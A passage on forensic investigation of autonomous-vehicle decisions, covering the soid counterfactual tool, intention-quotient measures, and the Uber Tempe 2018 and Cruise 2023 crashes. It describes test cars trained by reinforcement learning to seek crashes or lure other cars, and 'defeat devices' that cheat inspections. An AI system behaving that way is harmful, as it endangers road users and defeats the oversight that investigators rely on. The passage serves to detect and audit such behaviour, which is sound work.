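Investigators don't have to write the logic themselves. In *soid*, a 2024 paper about the tool, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues describe a web page where the user picks the moment with a slider, changes the other cars' details from menus, and asks whether the car might or would have moved or stopped. They expect the user to be someone like a lawyer or regulator, with help from engineers, but they don't report any tests with such people.

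### Why did the car enter the junction?

In the main example, another car approaches a junction with its right turn signal on. The car under investigation doesn't have the right of way but drives in anyway. The other car goes straight instead of turning, and they collide. The car under investigation is at fault, but how seriously to treat the fault depends on why it drove in. Judson and colleagues cite the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked".

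They consider three kinds of car that could have caused this crash. A reasonable car moves, as many human drivers would, because the other car's signal indicates that it will turn. A reckless car moves whatever the risk. The third kind looks for opportunities to crash without flagrantly breaking traffic law, perhaps as part of insurance fraud, and drives on if it finds none.

The same verbal explanation fits the reasonable car and the crash-seeking one: going straight probably wouldn't cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. Judson and colleagues therefore propose two counterfactual questions:

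1. Could a different turn signal have kept the car still?
2. If it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn, would it have waited?

The second question tests whether the car would lure the other car into a crash. A car that reaches the junction first can normally go, but one that seeks crashes might wait for the other car to pull out in front of it.

| Kind of car | Could a different signal have kept it still? | Would it have waited after arriving first? |
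|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Reckless | No | No |
| Crash-seeking | No | Yes |

### Three trained cars

To test soid, the researchers staged the crash in Duckietown, a driving simulator. They used one C program with three decision models, each trained by reinforcement learning with different rewards. The "standard" car's rewards favoured speed but heavily penalised crashes. The "impatient" car gained 2,000 points for finishing its journey and lost nothing for a collision. The "pathological" car gained 500 points for a collision and only 50 for finishing. soid worked from the program and its logs, without access to the simulator.

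| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car decide to move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 seconds |
| Might it have stayed still if the signal had been different? | Yes | No | No | 8 seconds |
| The same question, with an irrelevant third car among the inputs | Yes | No | No | 16 to 17 seconds |
| Might it have stayed still if the signal, the position or both had been different? | Yes | No | Yes | 2 to 5 minutes |

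The answer to the first question confirms that the program instructed the car to move, which rules out brake failure as the explanation. The other answers distinguish the three cars, and Judson and colleagues conclude that soid revealed the behaviour they expected from each.

However, the last question in the table differs from the one about bait because it lets the signal vary as well as the position. Its range includes the original position, so it covers every case in the second question, and the standard car was bound to get another yes whether or not it would have waited after arriving first. The pathological car's yes is more informative. That car moved at the original position whatever the signal, so it must stay still for at least one other position. But in that case, the car may not have arrived first, or the other car may have been signalling.

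To ask about bait directly, an investigator would set the signal to "no turn", limit the other car to positions outside the junction, and ask whether the car would wait. The 2024 paper weakens the question to whether the car "might" have waited.

Even a clear yes wouldn't prove that the car was built to cause crashes. If a bug reversed the program's right-of-way input, the car would drive in when it should give way and wait when it was free to go, which could produce the same two answers as baiting. The researchers knew what they had rewarded, but someone investigating a real crash would need to check the code, the training rewards or the company's documents.

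Judson and colleagues use "intention" to mean that a car's behaviour is consistent with pursuing a purpose, without claiming that the car has a mind. They expect responsibility to fall on whoever deployed it. They leave open how a court should treat apparent intent that comes from a software fault when the company's records show that it had no such intent. The reversed input would be an example.

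The 2024 paper adds a "defensive" car, which doesn't crash in this scenario. The comparison is useful to an investigator because it shows that another version of the software could have avoided the collision.

### Sharing the blame between machines

A second example, worked through only on paper, involves a roadside system that warns cars at a junction. A pedestrian crosses against the signal, hidden from one car by a turning truck. The roadside system mistakes her for a cyclist and warns the car about one. By the time the car's own sensors identify her correctly, the car can't avoid hitting her.

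The investigator asks whether the warning led the car to brake, and whether a warning about a pedestrian would have led it to brake harder. Two yes answers suggest that the roadside system's mistake contributed to the crash, since the car may have braked enough for a faster-moving cyclist but not for a pedestrian. The mistake probably made little difference if both answers are no, because that suggests the warnings had little effect on the car's braking.

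Judson and colleagues list the first question as factual, but soid's factual questions only confirm what the program did with the logged inputs. A yes would show that the car braked after receiving the warning, not that the warning caused it to brake. To establish the cause, the investigator also has to ask whether the car would have braked without the warning.

### A correct decision tree with the wrong units

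The researchers also tested soid on a medical program that classifies people as at low or high risk of diabetes. The program calculates a person's body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and passes it to a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions learned from data. In the test, the program received pounds and inches but didn't convert them.

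The logged weight was about 250 pounds. If the person was 70 inches tall, the correct BMI would be about 36, but the program would calculate 250 ÷ 70², or 0.05. The program classified the person as low-risk when it should have classified them as high-risk.

soid analyses both the decision tree and the calculation before it. A method that examined only the tree would find nothing wrong, because the tree correctly handled the number it received. soid confirmed the low-risk result in 0.8 seconds, then took four seconds to find that some other weight would have led to a high-risk result with everything else unchanged.

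Judson and colleagues conclude that the missing conversion contributed to the error. The yes alone doesn't show that, since weight should affect the result in a working program too. The weight the solver returns is a better clue. If the tree's cut-off were a BMI of 30, a person 70 inches tall would need to weigh 147,000 pounds to reach it without the conversion. An investigator could also limit the weight to between 100 and 600 pounds and ask whether the program would always return "low risk" for someone of that height. If the solver proved that it would, the result would be hard to explain without a fault in the calculation.

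### When soid can't give an answer

soid needs the program itself, including any trained decision model, so a company that refuses to provide it can block the investigation. The log and program must also be the ones from the crash. Judson and colleagues mention "defeat devices", software that cheats during inspections, and suggest logging methods that would make a substitution easier to detect. A proof about the wrong version may be entirely correct and still be irrelevant.

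The tests used programs in C. According to the 2024 paper, soid also supports C++ programs without decimal arithmetic, and other symbolic execution tools could extend it to languages such as Java. soid assumes the program makes no random choices. It doesn't yet support deep neural networks, so it couldn't analyse the vision-language-action models in the previous section.

Ranges of decimal numbers take a lot of computation to analyze, even in a small program. Adding the position range to the signal question increased the number of paths from 3 to 19 and made the analysis roughly 20 to 30 times slower. Analyzing a planner with hundreds of sensor readings could take far longer.

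Judson and colleagues also report that "would" and "might" questions took nearly the same time. They did when only the signal varied, but with the position range the pathological car's two answers took 166 and 280 seconds. Most of that difference came from the symbolic execution, which covered the same inputs both times, so the type of question may not have caused it.

The investigator can choose a situation that could never have occurred, because soid limits each variable separately and can't easily express a rule that links two of them. If she set separate limits on the TurtleBot's laser distances, most of the cases within those limits would be infeasible. A "would" proof that covered these cases would still be valid, but a case returned for a "might" question could be useless.

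Investigators also need to ask about the right moment. If a car enters a junction too fast to stop, asking whether it would have braked at the line may produce a reassuring yes, even though the mistake was driving too fast ten seconds earlier. Like the behaviour-tree search, soid treats the logged inputs as correct.

soid also keeps the outside world still while the program makes its decision. It can prove that the car would have stayed at the line if the signal had been different, but not the outcome counterfactual that staying would have prevented a collision.

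### Measuring intention with a model of the street

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, look for evidence of intention with a model of the street. The model lists the possible states of the car, pedestrian and road, the car's possible actions, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. For any state, software can then calculate three probabilities of a collision:

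- *p*, if the car follows its own policy
- *p*ₘₐₓ, if it follows the policy most likely to cause a collision
- *p*ₘᵢₙ, if it follows the policy least likely to cause one

The *intention quotient* measures how close the car comes to the most dangerous policy, and the *scope of agency* measures how much its choices matter:

intention quotient = (*p* − *p*ₘᵢₙ) ÷ (*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*ₘᵢₙ)

scope of agency = *p*ₘₐₓ − *p*ₘᵢₙ

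Suppose a collision has a probability of 0.93 under the car's policy, 0.98 under the most dangerous policy and 0.80 under the safest. The quotient is 0.13 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.72, which on its own might suggest intention. But the scope of agency is only 0.18, because even the safest policy would probably have hit the pedestrian. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which uses the same measures, explains that there isn't enough evidence of intention when the car's actions have little effect on the result.

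For a sequence of states, the method averages the scope of agency and takes a weighted average of the quotients, with more weight on states where the car had more influence. Cano Córdoba and colleagues required an average scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. They counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. They left out comparison policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since a car that never moves would set an unfair standard.

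The method was tested on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing, where the road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. The quotient was 0.73 and the scope of agency was 0.18, so the result was inconclusive. The software then created similar scenarios by changing how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. With 20 of these added, the average quotient rose to 0.84 and the average scope of agency to 0.50, enough for a finding of intention.

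They also compared this car with two others in the same scene:

| Car | Scenarios used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence either way |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The first car's figures differ slightly from those above because the earlier ones are averages over five runs.

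The first and third cars only just reached the required scope of agency, which is an average that depends on the conditions the investigator allows. Including more dry roads would probably raise it and including more ice would lower it, so two investigators could disagree about whether there is enough evidence even if they agree about the car. They should choose the ranges of conditions before seeing the results. The model also counts some near misses as collisions because it defines a collision using a distance of five metres.

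A high quotient doesn't distinguish recklessness from intent to harm. A car that ignored pedestrians and always accelerated might come close to the maximum probability of a collision without seeking one. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no information on what the car "believes" about the world and can provide only incomplete evidence of intention. soid's question about bait is more useful here, because a reckless car would go through a clear junction, while a crash-seeking one would wait.

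The quotient estimates whether the car had a real chance to avoid the collision, which soid can't do. But it requires a correct model of the street, including how the pedestrian was likely to react. The test model had about 120,000 states for one car and one pedestrian, and the researchers chose the pedestrian's probabilities themselves. After a real crash, the company and the injured person would probably argue about those probabilities. They would have less to dispute in a soid proof about the program, provided they agreed on the log and the software version.

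## Tempe, 2018: the braking that did not happen

Researchers staged the crashes used to test soid, using cars they had trained themselves. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never braked hard. The operator behind the wheel, who was there to take over in an emergency, was looking down. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash, draws on data that the car recorded, so we can work out what happened to most of the alternatives.

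### The last six seconds

The table follows NTSB's timeline. "Other" was the software's label for an object it couldn't identify.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | Laser sensor detects her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
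| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two above | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second pause begins |
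| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Pause ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the pause because it was due to turn right at the next junction, not because of Herzberg.

The software used the label to predict where she would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Whenever the label changed, it did not use the positions it had recorded under the old one. So it had more than five seconds of evidence that something was crossing the road, but never used more than a short stretch of it at once. Even when a label lasted long enough to give it some history, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

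The software never labelled her a pedestrian. That label might have helped, because the software could use a pedestrian's speed to predict a crossing if the label stayed the same. Otherwise, it didn't expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people doing so.

The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes.

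### Two rules that held back the brakes

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, explains what the software did in an emergency. It defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require either of the following:

- braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity)
- increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second squared each second

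The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber said it had added this pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the system did not alert her that the pause had begun.

After the pause, the software checked whether braking within the two limits would prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

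Under these rules together, the car would brake hard in very few emergencies. The pause began only when braking within the limits was too weak to prevent a collision. A second later the car would be closer, so the same braking could be enough only if the hazard had moved or the software had changed its estimate.

According to the final report, the system could brake in some emergencies and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. METRO Magazine had earlier reported a simpler account from Uber, which said that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control and that the system was not designed to alert the operator.

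### What became of each alternative

Each action the car didn't take has a different explanation:

| Action not taken | Evaluated, blocked or never generated? |
|---|---|
| Slow down early | Never generated, as far as the timeline shows. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, no predicted path entered the car's lane |
| Steer around her | Generated at 1.5 seconds and abandoned at 1.2, when it would no longer have worked |
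| Brake hard at 1.2 seconds | Evaluated, at least to the extent of finding that it would exceed the limits, then blocked by design |
| Alert the operator at 1.2 seconds | Never generated. The design included no alert until the pause ended |
| Use Volvo's automatic braking | Blocked by design. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving |

A list of rejected actions would probably have contained only steering and hard braking. Calling hard braking "rejected" would have been misleading, because a rule had prevented the car from doing it. The software had not compared hard braking with carrying on and found it worse. A useful log would record that rule.

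Slowing down early was probably the most important alternative, and a list of rejected actions would not have included it. Four seconds before impact the car was about 76 metres away, so it could have stopped with steady braking of about 0.27 g, well within Uber's limits. Investigators could not have told why it didn't if the car had not recorded its labels and predicted paths.

The data from Volvo's system doesn't help with the last row, because the module that would have recorded its warnings and braking was inactive. With nothing to replay, someone had to simulate the system to find out what it would have done.

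### Volvo's 20 simulations

Volvo ran the simulations itself. It varied Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle across 20 versions because the video didn't show either exactly. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds, though the NTSB doesn't say whether these times are averages or applied to every version. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

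In the 17 successful versions, slowing the car gave her time to walk out of its path. Volvo assumed that she would keep walking in a straight line at a constant speed. In the video of the crash, she looks towards the car about a second before the impact. If braking had made her stop or step back, some versions might have ended differently, although the car would have been moving more slowly than in the real crash.

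The speeds for the other three versions are also hard to reconcile with the system's specifications. NTSB says the system could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian, or 30 mph for a cyclist. The car was travelling at almost 44 mph when the simulated braking began, so the full reduction would leave it at about 14 to 16 mph. NTSB doesn't explain the difference.

Tests with real cars support Volvo's general conclusion, though they do not confirm the figure of 17 out of 20. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested the same model at the same speed on a closed track, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

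Neither test shows what would have happened if Uber had left Volvo's braking on and changed nothing else. The two companies had considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo's simulation assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so it left out the interference. The result therefore applies to an ordinary Volvo, or to a test car with both problems fixed. Uber fixed them after the crash by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would have priority.

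### Uber's revised software

In the other main simulation, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018, six months after the crash. The NTSB reports that this version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

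This is a replay with changed software, so it first supports the decision counterfactual that the new version would have braked. The outcome is also fairly certain, because the car had so much room to stop that it doesn't matter much whether the pedestrian would have kept walking or stopped.

The replay doesn't show which change to the software changed the result. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, had no one-second pause, and included other changes that the NTSB doesn't list. Investigators could have learned more by adding the changes to the old software one at a time, then in pairs. Keeping the history might not have been enough if the software had still predicted that a "bicycle" would follow the lane.

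Uber's engineers also knew about the crash when they revised the software, so success on this one scene is weak evidence that the new version would detect other people crossing at night.

### What an attentive operator could have done

The NTSB estimated whether the operator could have avoided the crash from the road layout, the lighting and braking tests, without a simulation. When the car left a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg was in the area an attentive driver would normally watch. The NTSB calculated that the operator could have stopped in time if she had braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds. It concluded that, had she been attentive, she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

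The estimate looks cautious. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the time the car needed to stop, 2.1 seconds, from the time left before impact. But a braking car covers less ground in the same time than one that keeps its speed. From 44 mph, full braking would have stopped the car in about 21 metres, a distance it covered in about 1.1 seconds at that speed. The operator could therefore have braked almost a second later than the NTSB's limit and still stopped just short of Herzberg, if the brakes had responded immediately.

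At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, based on its recorded speeds. By the same arithmetic, stopping in that distance would have taken about 0.85 g of braking, more than Uber's limit of 0.71 g but less than the 0.92 g that Tempe police calculated the car could manage on that road.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at the point of impact |
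|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| As hard as Uber's limits allowed, with no pause | 30 to 35 mph |
| The same, but with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash | 23 mph |
| Full braking at once | Stops about 1.5 metres short |

These are rough calculations, not NTSB's results, and they ignore any delay in the brakes. A delay of 0.2 seconds would change the last row from no impact to an impact at about 14 mph. The second row shows how much the limit on how fast braking could build up mattered. Under that limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, which was more time than the car had before impact.

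The question "Would hard braking have saved her?" is too vague, because the answer depends on how hard the car is assumed to brake, how quickly the braking builds up, and when it begins.

### Where the but-for test fails

Each of Uber's two emergency braking rules could block hard braking 1.2 seconds before impact, so the but-for test is difficult to apply to either.

Call the first rule "the pause". The second allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the crash, so call it "the prevention-only rule". From NTSB's description, removing them would have had these effects:

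| The pause | The prevention-only rule | When hard braking begins |
|---|---|---|
| In force | In force | Never |
| Removed | In force | Never, because braking within the limits couldn't prevent the crash |
| In force | Removed | 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to make a noticeable difference |
| Removed | Removed | 1.2 seconds before impact |

NTSB doesn't report a test of either rule on its own. Without the pause, the alert and the gradual slowdown would also have started a second earlier, which might have helped slightly. For a simpler example, suppose that the software had no alert or gradual slowdown, and that hard braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have saved Herzberg. The report doesn't support either of these assumptions.

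In the constructed case, let each rule have the value 1 if it is in force and 0 if it isn't. Then

hard braking in time = (1 − pause) × (1 − prevention-only rule)

On the night of the crash, both rules were in force and the result was 0. Changing either one to 0 still gives 0, so by the but-for test neither rule caused the failure to brake. The engineer responsible for each rule could truthfully say that removing it alone would have made no difference. But changing both rules to 0 gives 1, and Herzberg survives.

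An investigator can avoid this problem by removing rules in combination, as Love and colleagues' search over a behaviour tree does. But finding the pair does not settle whether each rule counts as a cause.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl's definition of an *actual cause*, meaning a cause of one particular event, handles such cases by allowing the investigator to change other parts of the situation before applying the test. In simplified form, it has three conditions:

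1. The supposed cause and the outcome both really happened.
2. There is some way to set other variables so that the outcome depends on the supposed cause. With the cause still present, the outcome must happen despite those settings, including when only some of them apply or when variables on the path from cause to outcome go back to their actual values.
3. The supposed cause contains nothing unnecessary.

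The test for the pause first sets the prevention-only rule to 0. The car then fails to brake with the pause in force but brakes without it. The failure depends on the pause, so the pause is a cause. Swapping the two rules in this test shows that the prevention-only rule is a cause too. Halpern later proposed a stricter version that allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. Under that version, the two rules together are the cause, and each is part of it.

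The result also depends on how much detail the model includes. In the simple formula the two rules act at the same time, but in Uber's software the pause came first. During that one-second pause, the software wasn't yet applying the prevention-only rule, which would have blocked hard braking only if the pause had not already blocked it.

Suppose the model has an extra variable for whether the prevention-only rule actually blocked braking at 1.2 seconds, and its value on the night was "no". To test that rule, an investigator removes the pause, and the rule then blocks the braking. But condition 2 also requires that the car still not brake when the extra variable is set back to "no". With nothing blocking it, the car brakes, so the rule fails the test, and only the pause caused the lack of braking at 1.2 seconds. The rule took effect at 0.2 seconds, when the pause had ended.

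The second model is closer to what happened, and the car's data supports it by showing when the pause began and ended. If the log had recorded only "no emergency braking", an investigator couldn't have chosen between the models. But removing only the pause would have left the other rule able to block the brakes, so both rules needed attention for safety, and Uber changed both.

The definition doesn't rank causes. Herzberg's decision to cross and the operator's inattention also qualify under most reasonable models. NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the crossing, and the state's weak oversight as contributing factors. Visual Expert objects that the contributing factors don't mention the faults in the driving system. NTSB criticised the braking rules elsewhere in its findings, but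 readers who see only the probable cause will learn much more about the operator's phone than about the pause.

### The objection from safety science

Some people who study accidents think investigators should be wary of counterfactuals. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that a list of things people could have done describes a world that didn't exist and doesn't explain what they actually did. Hindsight makes the right action look obvious, even if it wasn't obvious at the time.

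The software engineer Lorin Hochstein makes a similar argument about computer failures in *The problem with counterfactuals*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity. If 90% of a team's email alerts require no action, the team learns to ignore them. Saying afterwards that the team should have paid attention to the alerts hides the problem that needs fixing. Hochstein would rather ask "how was it that doing X made sense to them at the time?"

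Nygard, who also writes about software failures, adds that something that didn't happen can't cause anything. In his example, a disk fills up with old files and stops a company's software builds. People blame the lack of clean-up or monitoring, or the developers who didn't delete their files. Doing any of these things would have prevented the failure, but so would an unlimited number of others, including never having used that kind of system. Whoever is responsible for the omission being blamed feels accused and points to someone else's, and people stop learning from the failure. Nygard recommends turning each counterfactual into a proposal, such as "If we configure file purging, then this won't happen again".

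The Tempe operator could almost certainly have prevented the crash by watching the road, but that doesn't explain why she wasn't watching. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had recently removed the second person from its test cars and rarely checked the videos of its operators. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails. Simply replacing her with a more careful operator would have left those conditions in place.

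NTSB did investigate them, so counterfactuals don't have to end an inquiry. Most of its recommendations are also forward-looking, as Nygard advises. For example, it asked Arizona to require companies to plan for inattentive operators before testing, and it asked Uber's self-driving group to finish setting up a formal safety management system. According to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the recommendation to Uber's group was closed in April 2024, after another developer had acquired the group.

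### How far a recording answers the objection

The objection is weaker for the software's own decisions, because its options at the time are on record. Investigators can list the actions this version could propose and the rules that could block them, so the number of alternatives is finite.

A replay also keeps hindsight out of the software's decision, since the program receives only the data it had at that moment. This allows a precise answer to Hochstein's question. The software carried on 2.5 seconds before impact because it had labelled Herzberg a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

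Nygard's point about omissions can also be answered. Not braking was an omission, but the start of the pause was an event with a recorded time. An investigator can say that the software suppressed braking and that the car therefore kept most of its speed. The investigator still needs a counterfactual to show that the suppression mattered.

Recording the system's options can also help investigators assign blame more fairly. The software's data let them see that Uber's design had left the operator to handle the emergency without an alert until 0.2 seconds before the impact. Without that data, the most visible alternative by far would have been for the operator to look up.

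But investigators can't tell from the data why Uber chose that design. Uber was worried about false alarms, and NTSB accepts that a brief pause may be technically reasonable. In 25 of the test fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. NTSB doesn't say whether these influenced the decision, but they show why a company might fear unnecessary braking. Investigators need interviews and design documents to find out what the engineers knew and which other designs they considered.

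A camera can record where the operator looked, and replaying the software can show what an earlier alert would have required. Neither can establish whether she would have responded to that alert in time, or whether she would have put her phone away if a colleague had been sitting beside her.

Hindsight can also affect which decisions investigators choose to replay. After Tempe, they would naturally examine the pause that did harm. To judge the rule fairly, they would also need to examine the pauses that prevented needless braking, which the crash data doesn't include. Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. If the company had kept the data from those trips, it could have replayed every pause without the rule and counted how often the car would have braked hard needlessly.

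Uber reported that false alarms hadn't increased after it removed the pause. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms on the 45 mph road in Tempe.

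## San Francisco, 2023: a robotaxi that pulled over instead of staying put

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. Unlike Uber's car in Tempe, which never braked hard, the taxi braked and stopped, but it then moved off again with her underneath. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the agencies that regulated its taxis.

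The pedestrian had walked into the road against the signal and paused in the lane beside the robotaxi's. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there, threw her into the robotaxi's path, and later fled. In Exponent's timeline, zero is the moment the robotaxi hit her:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right |
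| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects a wheel problem and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

### Why pull over and not stay stopped?

The collision explains why the car stopped, but not why it pulled over instead of staying where it was. Both were possible responses, and staying put required no manoeuvre.

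After any impact, Cruise's software estimated how severe it was, based partly on what the car had hit and whether the impact was to the front, rear, left or right. It then chose a response. In an *emergency stop*, the car stayed where it was. In an *outermost lane stop*, used for less severe collisions, it moved to the edge of the road to get out of traffic.

The software used its tracking data from just before the impact to work out the location. The pedestrian was lying face down on the road, and the laser sensors supplying this data could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, classified the collision as a side impact, and chose the outermost lane stop.

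The choice to pull over did not by itself require the car to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled in the software's map, so the software ruled out the car's position as a stopping place and drove on to find another.

The robotaxi could have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped after 20 because the left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. The software had briefly detected the pedestrian's legs while she was under the car, but it never classified or tracked them.

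### What would have kept it still

The main decision counterfactual is that the car would have stayed put if the software had classified the impact as frontal. Exponent's findings also suggest a second one, about the map:

| Impact classified as | Lane edge on the map | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Front | Right or wrong | Stays put |
| Side | Right | Probably stays put, since it is already in an acceptable place |
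| Side | Wrong | Pulls over |

The car moved off only because both mistakes occurred, so correcting either one would probably have kept it in place. Both mistakes therefore pass the but-for test as causes, unlike the two rules in Tempe, either of which could block hard braking on its own.

Exponent calls the classification the root cause and the map a contributing factor. The but-for test gives no grounds for ranking them, but there is a practical reason to do so, because the wrong classification could have made the car pull over even with a perfect map if it had been in an inner lane.

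Recognising a person would not have made the car stay put. When the software chose its response to a collision, it treated pedestrians and all other objects that weren't vehicles alike. Exponent concluded that the car's intermittent recognition of her as a pedestrian made no difference to that choice, for which the software needed her location. Cruise's chief legal officer told a colleague that regulators were mainly concerned that the car "did not distinguish between a person and another object" underneath it.

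Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the recall notice for the software on 950 vehicles, supports the main counterfactual. It attributes the pull-over to the software misclassifying the crash as a side impact and doesn't mention the map. Cruise says that with its update to the collision detection software, the car "would have remained stationary".

However, Cruise doesn't explain what the update changed. The new software may classify such an impact as frontal, or it may still classify the impact as a side one but keep the car stopped afterwards. Either change would make Cruise's statement true. To find out which was made, an investigator could replay the crash twice, once with the old software and the impact set to "front", and once with the new software and the original data.

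Readers of the published report can't do this, or even check the rule on paper, because Cruise redacted Exponent's analysis to protect business information. The list of factors the software uses to rate a collision stops after "the object type".

### Could anyone have avoided the first impact?

Exponent used calculations, not simulations, to determine when the car had to brake to avoid touching the pedestrian. It had to begin at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, when it was 21.5 feet away. She landed in its lane at that moment, and the software reacted about half a second later. Braking sooner within that half-second would have made the impact less severe, but Exponent didn't calculate by how much.

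Exponent also concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. But by Exponent's own figures, the robotaxi had 2.1 seconds between the Nissan's collision and the last moment to brake, which is a long time for a computer. If the software had braked at once for a collision in the next lane, the robotaxi would have stopped short of where it hit her.

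The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them. But it checked only whether either path would cross the robotaxi's own, not what might happen if the two collided. Exponent lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

Exponent assumed that a human driver in the robotaxi's place would take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, then brake for 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Even the shortest total, 3.1 seconds, is longer than the 2.9 seconds available after the Nissan hit the pedestrian. But this comparison seems to repeat the simplification in the NTSB's estimate for Tempe, since a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. By Exponent's stopping calculation, a driver who braked within 2.1 seconds of the Nissan hitting her would have avoided her.

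Only drivers at the fast end of the range would have managed that, and some wouldn't have noticed the first collision. Exponent's conclusion that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the pedestrian still looks right, but the margin is smaller than its calculations suggest.

After the impact, the robotaxi compares much worse with an alert human driver. Exponent judged that an alert driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. It is harder to establish how the pedestrian's injuries would have differed had the car stayed put, because it had already run over her before it first stopped. In its suspension order, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote that the pull-over "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

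### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car had moved after the collision, apparently with the pedestrian underneath. He had worked this out from data at the company's remote assistance centre. More than 100 employees knew before Cruise began briefing officials that day.

Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and wait for questions. Staff preparing to meet the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, discussed the second movement and called it the "Biggest issue candidly" in their notes. But Wood's internet connection kept failing during the meeting, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Much the same happened an hour later with the DMV.

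That afternoon, officials from the city's transport, police and fire departments watched the video without interruptions, which let them see what had happened. They asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it was.

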